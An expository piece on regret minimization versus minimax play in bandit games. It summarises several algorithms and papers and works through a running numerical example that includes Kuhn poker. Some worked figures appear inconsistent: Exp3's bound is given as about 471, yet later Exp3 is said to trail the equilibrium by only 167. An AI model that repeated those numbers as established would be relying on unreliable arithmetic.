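A learner that already knows a minimax strategy, a mix of arms that secures the value of the game, can try to win more without risking much. *Best of Both Worlds: Regret Minimization versus Minimax Play* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this with bandit feedback. On average, the algorithm earns at most 1 less over the whole game than the minimax strategy would. Its ordinary regret is of order $\sqrt T/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability that the minimax strategy gives to any arm.

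The learner must know the number of rounds, and the minimax strategy must use every arm. Lattimore proved in 2015 that a learner can't keep its loss relative to a single arm below a constant without risking linear regret against the others. Such a learner would have to play that arm almost all the time and could miss an improvement in another. A minimax strategy that uses every arm gives the learner information without extra loss. If the minimax strategy leaves out some arms, the learner can run the algorithm on the arms it does use, but then competes only with the best of those.

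The algorithm starts by playing a version of Exp3 with a small probability $1/R$, where $R$ is Exp3's regret bound, and the minimax strategy otherwise. When some arm has beaten the minimax strategy by more than $2R$ in estimated payoff, the algorithm doubles this probability and restarts Exp3. In the phase where it plays Exp3 with probability $2^{k-1}/R$, the learner loses at most $2^{k-1}$ relative to minimax play. If the phase ends with a doubling, the learner has gained at least that much. Gains of 1, 2 and 4 in the first three phases therefore offset all but 1 of a possible loss of 8 in the fourth.

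Müller and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in matches of 1,000 rounds. The method didn't lose money against minimax play or a standard no-regret algorithm. It also learned to exploit an opponent who always bluffed with a jack, while minimax play won nothing extra from this mistake.

But the learner can be slow to exploit an opponent. In the running game, $\delta = 1/4$ and $R$ is about 471 for 10,000 rounds. If the opponent plays column A with probability 0.75, arm 1 outperforms the minimax strategy by 0.15 per round, so the first doubling comes after about 6,300 rounds. In a game of a million rounds, the learner starts following Exp3 all the time only around round 816,000.

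*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) improves the ordinary regret against oblivious adversaries to order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound of Müller and colleagues. If the minimax strategy plays some arm only 1% of the time, this improvement lowers the bound by a factor of ten.

With full information, the minimax strategy needn't use every arm. The algorithm in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* loses at most order $\log^2T$ relative to any chosen strategy. Its regret stays near $\sqrt T$ against adversaries and is of order $\log K\log^2T/\Delta$ against stochastic opponents. A learner that knows the payoff table and sees which columns the opponent plays has full information, so it can use this algorithm.

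### What the learner gives up by aiming only for the value

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that, against a fixed opponent who plays badly, an equilibrium strategy forfeits up to the difference between the best response's payoff and the value of the game. The paper uses restricted Nash responses to recover some of that payoff. In the running game, the equilibrium mix forfeits 1,500 over 10,000 rounds when the opponent plays column A with probability 0.75. Optimistic Payoff Balancing forfeits nearly as much in the long run because its adjustments keep it close to equilibrium.

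The learner doesn't have to make this sacrifice if the game has a strict pure equilibrium. Tsallis-INF then has Nash regret of order $\log T$ against every opponent and still learns to exploit a stochastic one. For example, if the opponent always plays column B in the game with payoffs of 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, the algorithm moves to arm 2 and earns nearly 0.9 per round, whereas the equilibrium arm would earn 0.7.

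In the running game, choosing Exp3 over the equilibrium mix risks a small loss for a larger possible gain. Exp3 guarantees an average total of at least 4,833 over 10,000 rounds against any opponent, which is 167 less than the 5,000 the equilibrium mix guarantees. Against the opponent who plays column A with probability 0.75, Exp3 guarantees at least 6,333. The equilibrium mix has the better guarantee only when the opponent plays column A in between about 42% and 53% of rounds.
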